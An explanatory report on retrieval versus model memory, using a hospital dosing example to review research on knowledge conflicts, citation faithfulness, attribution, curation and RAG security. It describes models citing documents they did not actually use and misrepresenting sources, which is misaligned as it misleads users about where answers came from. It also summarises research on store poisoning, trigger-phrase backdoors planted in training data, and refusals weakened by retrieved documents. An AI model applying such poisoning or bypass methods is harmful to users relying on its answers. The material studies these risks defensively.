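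The last column of the table shows how often models made the opposite mistake, abandoning a correct answer for a wrong document. GPT-4o did this in 60.8% of cases. If someone entered the new dose as 15 mg per kilogram by mistake, the assistant might well repeat it, even if the model had learned the right figure. Wu and colleagues found that supplying four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the wrong value but lowered their overall accuracy.

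In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o, yet was no more likely to ignore correct ones. This suggests that a model can get better at rejecting wrong documents without rejecting more correct ones. But *ClashEval* counted a document as wrong if it differed from a reference answer that the model never saw. The model has only its memory and the text it is given, and a typing error and a new guideline both contradict its memory. If developers train models to distrust documents that conflict with confident knowledge, they could weaken the pharmacist's control over the facts she most needs to update.

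The wording of the document might help the model tell the two apart. The pharmacist could add a line to the new guideline stating that it replaces the 10 mg dose, with the date and the reason. Wu and colleagues changed only the values, so their results don't show how much such a line would help.

### Models that carry fewer facts

Some people in the field would prefer models to know less. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that gives up most encyclopaedic knowledge in exchange for capability. It might recognise the name of a medieval king but would have to look up the year he died. Karpathy's motive is efficiency, since such a model could run permanently on a personal computer. The design would also suit the pharmacist, because a model cannot revert to a 10 mg dose it never learned.

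However, looking things up also takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search well. A doctor who types an abbreviation for a drug will get poor results from an assistant that doesn't recognise it. Yeh and Li also found that Gemma3-27B made worse use of a relevant document on hard questions, and by their definition a model with fewer facts faces more of these. Hard questions may also have been harder to answer from a document for other reasons, so this doesn't show that removing facts from a model would make it worse at using documents. But a developer couldn't assume that the model would still use them as well.

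Other researchers are trying to separate lookup from computation inside the model. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with a built-in memory that the network reads from as it processes text. Adding the memory raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on questions about laboratory protocols from 46% to 53%, but lowered that of a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B from 60% to 39%. Bi and colleagues conclude that a model should use such a memory selectively, since it can disrupt reasoning that was already working.

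At least one large developer has acted on part of the idea. In its 2024 technical report on Phi-3, a family of small models, Microsoft described removing some facts from the training data, such as the result of a particular day's football match, to leave more capacity for reasoning. This is a form of data filtering, although it left plenty of factual knowledge in. Research groups have gone further and trained models to keep facts in a database.

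A few commercial models also have some of the right traits. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like this may suit systems that pass hard questions to external tools. Low recall is expected in a small model, though, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic deliberately left facts out.

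The leading models are moving in the other direction, with the best accuracy rising from 39% to 67%. Developers also have a commercial reason to continue. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the company's main index of model intelligence, and avoiding wrong answers a 5% weight. Models take that test without tools, so a cognitive core would get no credit for facts it could have looked up.

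## Tracing an answer to its source

When the document store and the model's memory give the same answer, the answer alone doesn't show which one it came from. A citation doesn't necessarily show this either, because "the answer has a source" can mean three things. The weakest meaning is that the answer cites a document that exists. A stronger one is that the document supports the claim. The strongest is that the document caused the answer, so the model would have written something else if the document had been different.

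Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant for the dose on Sunday, the day before the issuing body withdraws the guideline. The retriever finds the guideline, but the model produces the figure of 10 mg per kilogram from its weights, then cites a matching passage. The guideline gives the same dose, so a doctor who checks the citation will be satisfied, even though the guideline had no effect on the answer.

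This does no harm on Sunday. On Monday the pharmacist replaces the guideline, and on Tuesday the same model may write 10 mg again and cite the new document, which gives 5 mg. A careful doctor will notice the mismatch, but a doctor in a hurry will see a citation to the current guideline and may trust the wrong dose more than if the answer had cited nothing. The pharmacist can control the answer through the document only if the model uses the document to produce it, but a reader who follows the citation can check only whether the document supports the answer.

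### How often citations hold up

An early way to measure support came from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, gives a model a question and some 100-word passages, and asks for an answer that cites passages for each statement. A second model then judges whether each statement follows from its citations. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if statement s follows from the passages P, and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s that cites the set of passages C,

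citation recall = φ(C, s)

A statement with no citation scores 0. ALCE also measures citation precision, which penalises padding. It counts a citation c as irrelevant if c does not support s by itself and the other citations support s without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

When given five passages, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on a set of ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on how-and-why questions from Reddit. GPT-4 scored slightly lower on both. The automatic recall scores matched human judgements 85.1% of the time.

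Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On the factual questions, correctness was 38.3%, close to the 40.4% it reached when the model had read the passages, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. On the Reddit questions, the answers from memory scored higher on correctness (18.6% against 12.0%), but only 15.5% of their statements were supported by the cited passages. Checking for support exposed the citations added after the fact because much of what the model wrote from memory resembled no passage in the search results. The same check would not expose the hospital's assistant on Sunday, when its memory and the store agree.

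Those models are from 2023, but later products still have sourcing problems. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20% (EBU, 2025). Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. That figure covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it combines answers that cite nothing with answers whose source does not support them.

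Gemini accounts for much of the total. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's. If each of the four assistants supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one.

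In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked far more citations. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten search-equipped models from five companies, fetched the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare each citing sentence with its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented the source, usually by attributing a claim to it that it did not contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. GPT-5's rate was 42.3% even though it chose better sources than Claude Haiku did, with fewer blogs and more official institutions, so citing a good source does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. Some of these failures may be artefacts, since a page fetched later can differ from the text a search engine gave the model.

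Support can be even weaker in the long reports that deep-research agents write after many rounds of searching. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models in this role in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the linked page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

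The scoring is strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, and a claim the judge was unsure about counts as unsupported. Even so, the decline is a warning about agentic search, which did very well on company filings. The filings questions had short answers and a closed document store, while here the models wrote long reports from the open web.

Some citations do not lead to a real document. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two deep-research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight search-equipped models. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. A hospital with its own document store can eliminate this error. The retriever gives each passage a number, and ordinary software can reject any citation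 to a number that is not in the retriever's log.

### Citations added after the fact

A judge can assess whether a document supports an answer by comparing the two texts, but finding out whether the document caused the answer takes an experiment. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite.

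They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer, Cohere, trained for RAG. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and marked the words that each citation covered, typically a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers copied that phrase onto the end of a different passage and asked again. Although a phrase without context is a poor reason to cite a passage, when the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

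Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control that the original lacked. They measured

effect = P(cites the passage | phrase added) − P(cites the passage | no phrase added)

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for some other claim. Without the phrase, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen them for that reason. With the phrase added, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, so the high rate doesn't show that the phrase increased citations. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the rate without the phrase was zero, and adding the phrase raised it by between 2.9 percentage points on web text and 14.8 points on one of the Wikipedia sets.

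In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The choice of model may explain only part of the gap between 57% and 14.8%. Cohere's template has Command R+ write an answer without citations before writing one with them, which seems likely to encourage post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, whether or not the original statement reappeared.

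Neither figure measures the share of answers that came from memory. In the Batman example, the model may well have taken the name from the article about Ledger and only got the citation wrong. Conversely, a model that answers from memory and then picks a supporting passage would pass the test. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the phrase is in the passage, a model that cites that passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The hospital can still conclude that a citation is weak evidence of what caused an answer.

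Training for accuracy does not seem to reduce post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. Two of them post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more. The agents had to use fixed passages instead of searching, and the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. But the rewards did not depend on citations, so there was little reason to expect the citations to improve. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running their test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the added words.

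### Matching answers to training text

If the prompt contains no documents, the content of an answer has to come from training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data for the answer's wording. It works on the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The training data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

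The tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows each position, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given point in the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that point would fall in the index. One of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match, so a single lookup is enough. The tool runs these lookups for all starting points in parallel.

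Most of the matches are ordinary phrases, so the tool scores each one by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens:

score = p(t₁) · p(t₂) · … · p(tₖ)

A low score means a long or unusual match. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many keywords they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

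Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. In the hospital's example, the words "10 mg per kilogram of body weight" probably appear on many pages about other drugs, and a match with one of those would have nothing to do with the guideline. The model may also have learned the dose from a table that writes it as "10 mg/kg", which the tool would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with code. After someone renames the variables, OLMoTrace still does well on very short snippets, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it often fails to rank the true source first.

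The tool can still give an investigator useful leads. If it matched the assistant's answer to the withdrawn guideline, the pharmacist would have a good idea of where to look next. But she would need the vendor to run the search, and most vendors don't share their training data.

### Estimating what a training document did

Influence functions address cause directly by estimating how a model's output would change if its developer retrained it without a particular document. *TRAK* (2023) uses "fact tracing" to mean searching for the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. It describes testing such methods by training a model further on a known set of texts, then looking at the questions it can answer only afterwards. The source of those answers should be in the set.

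Let z be one of n training documents, L(z) the model's error in predicting the text of z, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. If the developer left out z, the standard estimate is

change in log p(y | x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last term is a gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the error on z. The first gradient is the same kind of list for the probability of the answer. If the model learned the answer from z, a change to the weights that reduces the error on z also tends to make the answer more likely. The estimate is then negative, which means the answer would be less likely without z. The matrix H adjusts for how the weights interact.

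H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), a group at Anthropic found an approximation in 2023 that worked on models with 50 billion weights.

*Influcoder* (2026) points out that influence methods also need a gradient for every training document and every question. Computing the gradients for all the documents takes about as much work as training on the documents once, because training consists mostly of computing gradients. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so a developer has to compress the gradients to store them or compute them again for the next question. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens.

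Some versions need less compute. *Influcoder* trains a small network to approximate the rankings from influence functions. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) treats even one gradient per user question as too computationally demanding for large models, and replaces it with two ordinary runs of the model. A vendor could plausibly use such methods to investigate a serious error, but seems unlikely to run them on every answer for now.

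The estimates can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under investigation. A document can rank highly because it shares a different feature with the question, one that tends to occur alongside that property. The results varied with model size and the version of the method.

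A more basic difficulty is that the withdrawn dose appeared on so many pages that removing any one of them would barely change the answer. Each page would get a tiny influence score, even though the pages together are the whole reason the model writes 10 mg. *TiKMiX* estimates the influence of groups of documents, which fits this case better, but someone has to identify the group first.

### Training a model to cite from memory

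Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to train a model to cite, by itself, the document it learned from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B further on 390 million tokens of web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and invented documents. Adding each document's title to the end of its text hardly helped. On questions about the scientific papers, only 2.4% of the model's citations were to the right paper.

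Training the model on exercises that use the titles worked much better. Huang and colleagues had other models write 2.75 billion tokens of these exercises, seven times as much text as the documents. Some exercises name a document and ask about its contents, while others ask a question that draws on several related documents and give an answer that cites each one by title. The share of correct citations rose to 32.6% for the scientific papers and from 2.4% to 24.4% for the invented documents. When the model answers a question, software restricts its citations to titles on a fixed list, so it cannot make up a document.

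At least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong on every set of questions, which is far too many for a hospital. But the results kept improving as Huang and colleagues added training exercises, and larger models did better. A model that answers accurately may still fail to cite the right source. GPT-4.1, which had none of this training, scored 93% for accuracy on the scientific questions but never cited the right paper.

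Citing from memory required far less input than the retrieval system it was compared with, which needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question. It also did better than retrieval when the retriever was a weak keyword search. With a better retriever, citations to retrieved passages were more reliable, and combining both methods generally worked best.

Even a correct citation of this kind may not identify what caused the answer. The exercises teach the model which title belongs with which fact. For an invented document, that title is also the true source, because the fact appears nowhere else. For the old dose, the model would learn to name just one of the many documents that taught it the figure. That could still help the pharmacist, because if the assistant wrote 10 mg and cited the old guideline by name, software could check the title against a list of withdrawn documents and block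 the answer.

### Testing for cause with and without a store

The hospital can put an invented dose into a test copy of the store and ask again, which requires generating one more answer. The same experiment on training data requires another training run, and influence functions exist mainly to avoid retraining.

Replacing the guideline's dose with an invented one is a better test than deleting the guideline, because a model without a relevant passage may decline to answer even when it could answer from memory. If the pharmacist deleted the guideline and the assistant declined, she could wrongly conclude that the dose had come from the guideline when the model had been producing it from memory. If she inserts an invented dose and the assistant still answers 5 mg, she knows that this document doesn't determine the answer, though she may have to check whether another passage also gives 5 mg.

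Retrieval by itself therefore establishes only what the model received and, if software checks the citation, that the cited document exists. It also makes it possible to check whether the passage supports the claim and whether it caused the answer, but someone still has to compare the passage with the claim or run the experiment. Without retrieval, a developer can train the model to give some citations from its weights, and a developer with the training data can roughly estimate causes, though this takes considerable computation. A vendor's customer usually can't do either.

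For some operators, being able to trace an answer to its source is reason enough to keep retrieval. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), Alex Bowcut of the tax software company Sphere says his company still uses it because every conclusion its system reaches about tax law must have the correct legal citation and pass an expert's review. Bowcut is describing his own product, but the reasoning applies equally to a pharmacist who has to sign off on a dose.

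The hospital can limit the experiment to answers about drugs whose guidelines have changed since the model was trained, because this is where its memory is most likely to be wrong. The pharmacist already has a list of these drugs.

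## Choosing what the system may read

A pharmacist who traces a dose to a document can still get the wrong dose, because someone may have put a bad document in the document store. Curation covers what enters the store, who decides that, how the system ranks the documents, and when someone reviews them again.

How the retriever ranks documents can matter as much as which documents it may search. If it passes only the top five passages to the model, the model never receives a document that always ranks sixth. The pharmacist can therefore exclude a doubtful document, or keep it and have the retriever rank current national guidelines above it.

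### Closed collections and the open web

A closed store contains only what the operator has approved. The hospital could have a pharmacist read each guideline, record who approved it and set a date for the next review. Reading takes time, so this works only for small collections. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used English Wikipedia as a store, with 20.5 million paragraphs. At a minute each, reading them all would take one full-time employee about 170 years, so an operator who wants all of Wikipedia has to trust its editors.

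An assistant that searches the open web leaves its operator with even less control. Pages appear and change without the operator's approval, and the operator can do little more than block some sites and rank others higher. A block list covers only sites that someone has already identified as a problem.

A recent example is Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Critics soon pointed out inaccuracies in it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, the Guardian then found Grokipedia content in answers from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. The games-industry site 80 Level adds that this happened on more obscure topics. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia for a claim that the telecoms company MTN-Irancell has links to the office of Iran's supreme leader, a stronger claim than Wikipedia makes. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on subjects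 from petroleum production to Scottish ales.

OpenAI replied that its web search "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". It said it filters out links associated with severe harms, shows its sources through citations, and has programs to filter out low-credibility information. A filter for severe harms would not catch an exaggerated claim about a phone company, so the user here depends on the credibility programs and reading the citation.

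BBC reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to describe him as a talented hot dog eater by publishing an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Almost nobody searches for that subject, so his page had very little competition. An assistant may likewise have only a handful of pages to choose from when a doctor asks about a rare disease.

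### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

A closed store protects the hospital from pages like Germain's, but the system's answers may still be unsafe. An and colleagues, from Bloomberg and two American universities, found that most of the models they tested gave some unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless.

They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers also checked the paragraphs and found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets of five. The table shows the share of questions that received an unsafe answer.

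| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
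| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents had the larger effect per question, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate with retrieval was

P(unsafe) = 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

The first term covers the questions with only harmless paragraphs and makes up about four-fifths of the total. If the researchers had removed every harmful paragraph, and the affected questions had then had the same rate as the others, the overall rate would have fallen from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without retrieval.

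An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. Given a paragraph about police using GPS trackers to follow vehicles, one model explained how to use GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases the model added harmful material from its own weights, even though it was instructed to use only the paragraphs. It had withheld that same material when it had no documents.

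They suspect that safety training is responsible. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions asked on their own. A RAG prompt asks the model to summarise documents, and the refusals may not carry over to that task. They didn't test this explanation by looking inside the models, but they found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that adding more tended to make the behaviour worse.

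Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, so retrieval doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals. Gemma-7B's low rate is less reassuring because the model also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, which suggests it was simply bad at using documents.

The study selected paragraphs by keyword search, so some questions came with more useful paragraphs than others. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) instead controlled which documents the models received. It tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. Each model received no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random documents on safe topics.

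Every model gave the correct harmful information about three times as often or more when the input contained the answer. The rate rose from 26.0% to 90.7% for Ministral-3-8B and from 10.4% to 41.0% for Phi-4-14B. Documents on the same topic without the answer had much less effect, and clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when it had related ones, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then listed steps anyway.

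This confirms the second pattern in one model but casts doubt on how general it is. The two studies used different models and judges, and a paragraph that An and colleagues counted as harmless could still have contained part of an answer. Judges' verdicts are also uncertain, since the three classifiers that Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared agreed only moderately to substantially. Random documents produced the fewest harmful answers, partly because the models replied that they had no information, so a longer prompt alone does not seem to be the cause.

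The documents with harmful answers were ordinary Wikipedia articles, which most operators would consider a good source. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that what is safe to return to a trained intelligence officer may not be safe for a schoolchild. The hospital has the same problem with its toxicology reference, which lists the fatal doses of common drugs. A doctor treating an overdose needs that page, but if the hospital connected the same store to a chatbot on its public website, the page could reach someone at risk of suicide. Two of the five models, Ministral and Qwen, gave noticeably more harmful answers to questions about suicide and self-harm when their documents contained the answer. The hospital would need a smaller store for the public, however carefully it had reviewed the first one.

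### Refusals in models that can search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested models that decide for themselves when to search. Four small open models and GPT-4o-mini were run first without a search tool, then with one for Wikipedia, and then with two different ones for the open web.

On one set of harmful requests, the five models refused an average of 97% without search, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% or 83% with the open web, depending on the tool. Nearly the whole decline on this set came from adding Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining with broader access. Restricting an agent to a reputable collection such as Wikipedia would therefore have restored very few of the lost refusals.

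Llama-3.2-3B showed an even larger effect on questions that invite stereotyped answers, refusing 80% of them without search and 45% to 50% with it. A version of the same model altered to suppress refusals still refused 74% without search.

Yu and colleagues then varied the search, using Llama with Wikipedia. One retrieved document was enough to lower refusals, and extra searches with ten documents each lowered them only slightly further. Better search queries nearly tripled the share of relevant documents found but made little difference. Search had no significant effect on safety scores for harmless requests.

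Telling the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching, and to check its answer afterwards, recovered about a third of the average loss with Wikipedia on the harmful requests above. GPT-4o-mini refused less often with these instructions, although the difference was within the margin of error.

The instructions that come with a search tool may be partly the cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "search the web" and "summarize content" lead the model to focus on completing a task rather than judging the request. A year later, *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) still called it unclear which parts of an agent's context make it comply with requests that the same model would refuse in a chat. If the tool's instructions are the cause, choosing which documents the system may read will not solve the problem.

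None of these three studies tested the leading models of 2026, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results give some reason to hope that newer ones hold up better. But an operator shouldn't rely on a safety test run without documents. Qwen-2.5-7B ranked third safest of five models without documents and last with relevant documents. The hospital would have to test its chosen model with its own document store attached, and probably filter the answers as well.

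### Planted text in a store and in training data

An attacker can write a document to change the system's answer, and both a retrieval store and a training set are vulnerable to this.

The best-known result on poisoning a store is from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chose a question and a false answer, and could add a few texts to the store but not read it or query the model. When the attacker planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions from the Natural Questions set. The defences they tried, such as rewording the user's question and looking for unnatural text, were not enough. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported success with a single planted text per question.

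The size of the store gives little protection, because the retriever selects the few texts that best match a question. Five planted texts among millions only have to outrank the genuine texts on that one subject. Reviewing texts before admitting them does protect a closed store, since the experiments assume that the attacker can get a text in. That is easy on the open web, or in a store that copies pages from it, but in the hospital it would take a dishonest or careless employee.

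Training data also comes largely from the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

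A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the hidden phrase made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

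Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant for much larger models, or whether more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant during the first stage of training as gibberish. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them.

The 5 texts and the 250 documents have different effects, so the two numbers don't show that a store is fifty times easier to corrupt. The five texts change the answer to one question, and an attacker who wants to change a hundred answers needs about 500 of them. The 250 documents plant one behaviour, which then appears in any conversation containing the phrase. A poisoned model also carries that behaviour to every customer of the vendor, whereas text planted in the hospital's store affects only the hospital.

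The biggest difference is in repair. A planted text can influence an answer only if the retriever selects it, so it appears in the retriever's log next to the answer it changed. Once the pharmacist deletes the text and any copies, later prompts will not contain it. She may not find it until several doctors have read the wrong dose, but the model itself is unchanged.

Deleting a poisoned document after training doesn't undo its changes to the weights, which are spread across the network. The developer can retrain without it, but that is very expensive and requires knowing which documents were poisoned. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears.

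Further training is the cheaper option. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a hidden phrase, then continued training it on clean text alone. The effect faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. The damage to the weights is therefore not always permanent, but the developer can't remove it in one step or easily confirm that it has gone.

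### Leaving private text out

An attacker may want to read the store instead of changing it. If a system writes its answers from a private document, a user who asks the right questions may get it to repeat parts of that document.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured this with about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Their system was an early kind that retrieves at every word. It looks up contexts in the store that resemble the text so far, notes which word came next in each, and blends the result with the model's own prediction:

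p(y | x) = λ · p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and λ sets how much weight the store gets. The researchers then tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses from the emails by prompting the system.

They recovered none from GPT-2, a small model that had never seen the emails. They recovered 28 after fine-tuning it on the emails, 35 after putting the emails in the store without changing the weights, and 54 after doing both. Keeping private text out of the weights therefore did not protect it once it was in the store. For longer passages, the fine-tuned model produced more good reconstructions than the store did, 620 compared with 591.

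Removing the personal details before building the system reduced the number recovered to zero and barely affected how well the system predicted text. But the cleaning had to cover the model's weights too. When the researchers cleaned the store but processed the user's text with a model fine-tuned on the original emails, they recovered between 16 and 23 details.

GPT-2 is old, and current systems put whole passages in the prompt, so these counts are a poor guide to how much a modern assistant would leak. The general problem remains, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser list data extraction and poisoning among the main areas of research on RAG security. Permission checks during the search reduce the risk.

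The simplest protection is to leave documents out. The hospital's dosing assistant needs the new guideline and possibly the committee's reasons for it. It doesn't need the case notes of patients the old dose harmed, even though they may be in the same folder. Software can find phone numbers and email addresses fairly reliably, but a description of an unusual illness in a small town can identify a patient without either. Huang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to protect private information that is hard to recognise.

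### Who decides what users may learn

Whoever controls what a system may read partly controls what its users can learn. The pharmacist removes a guideline because it harms patients. With the same permissions, a hospital manager could remove a study that casts doubt on a drug the hospital buys at a discount. The doctors would get fluent, well-cited answers and have no reason to suspect that a study was missing.

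Web search has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A company that blocks an encyclopedia for its slant makes an editorial decision for hundreds of millions of users, even though many people would be glad if ChatGPT stopped citing Grokipedia. According to heise online, there is nothing wrong in principle with using a variety of sources, including Grokipedia.

Defenders of curation can reply that a model without a store isn't neutral either, because its developer's choice of training data also determines what users can learn. Developers leave material out to save capacity, as Microsoft did with Phi-3, or because they consider it dangerous, and users can rarely inspect those choices. If the hospital gave up its store, the doctors would depend on the developer's selection instead, and neither they nor the pharmacist would have any say in it.

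This reply is right about visibility, within limits. An auditor can list the documents in a store, compare the list with last month's and ask why a study disappeared, which nobody can do with a set of weights. But a doctor who sees only the answers can't make this check, and an auditor couldn't tell from the list that the retriever always ranks a study too low for the model to read it.

The reply also leaves out speed. A developer who wants to suppress a study through the training data has to find every page that mentions it and wait for the next model. The same ease of correction that makes a store valuable for safety lets the manager censor the study in an afternoon and reverse the change before an inspection.

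The hospital could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each removal, and by publishing the list of documents with the date and reason for every change. A manager with something to hide would be very unlikely to publish such a list voluntarily, so the requirement would have to come from outside the hospital, for example from a regulator or the doctors' professional body.

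## Removing and correcting information quickly

Once a colleague has approved removing the old guideline, the pharmacist wants the assistant to stop giving the 10 mg dose by the end of Monday. She can delete the file in seconds, but finding everything else that contains the same dose takes much longer, and she cannot change the model's weights.

### From decision to effect in a store

A document in a store exists in several forms. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical chain of document, passages, vectors, index and cache. A cache is a temporary copy of recent search results or finished answers. Deleting the file doesn't necessarily delete what the system made from it. If the hospital's assistant reuses finished answers to common questions, it could repeat Friday's 10 mg on Tuesday without searching the store.

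Deleting records from the index itself seems to work well. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented patient records in five vector databases and search libraries. They deleted the record that ranked first for a query, waited at least two to five seconds where a service needed time to update, and ran the query again. In all 270 trials, the deleted record was missing from the top 40 results.

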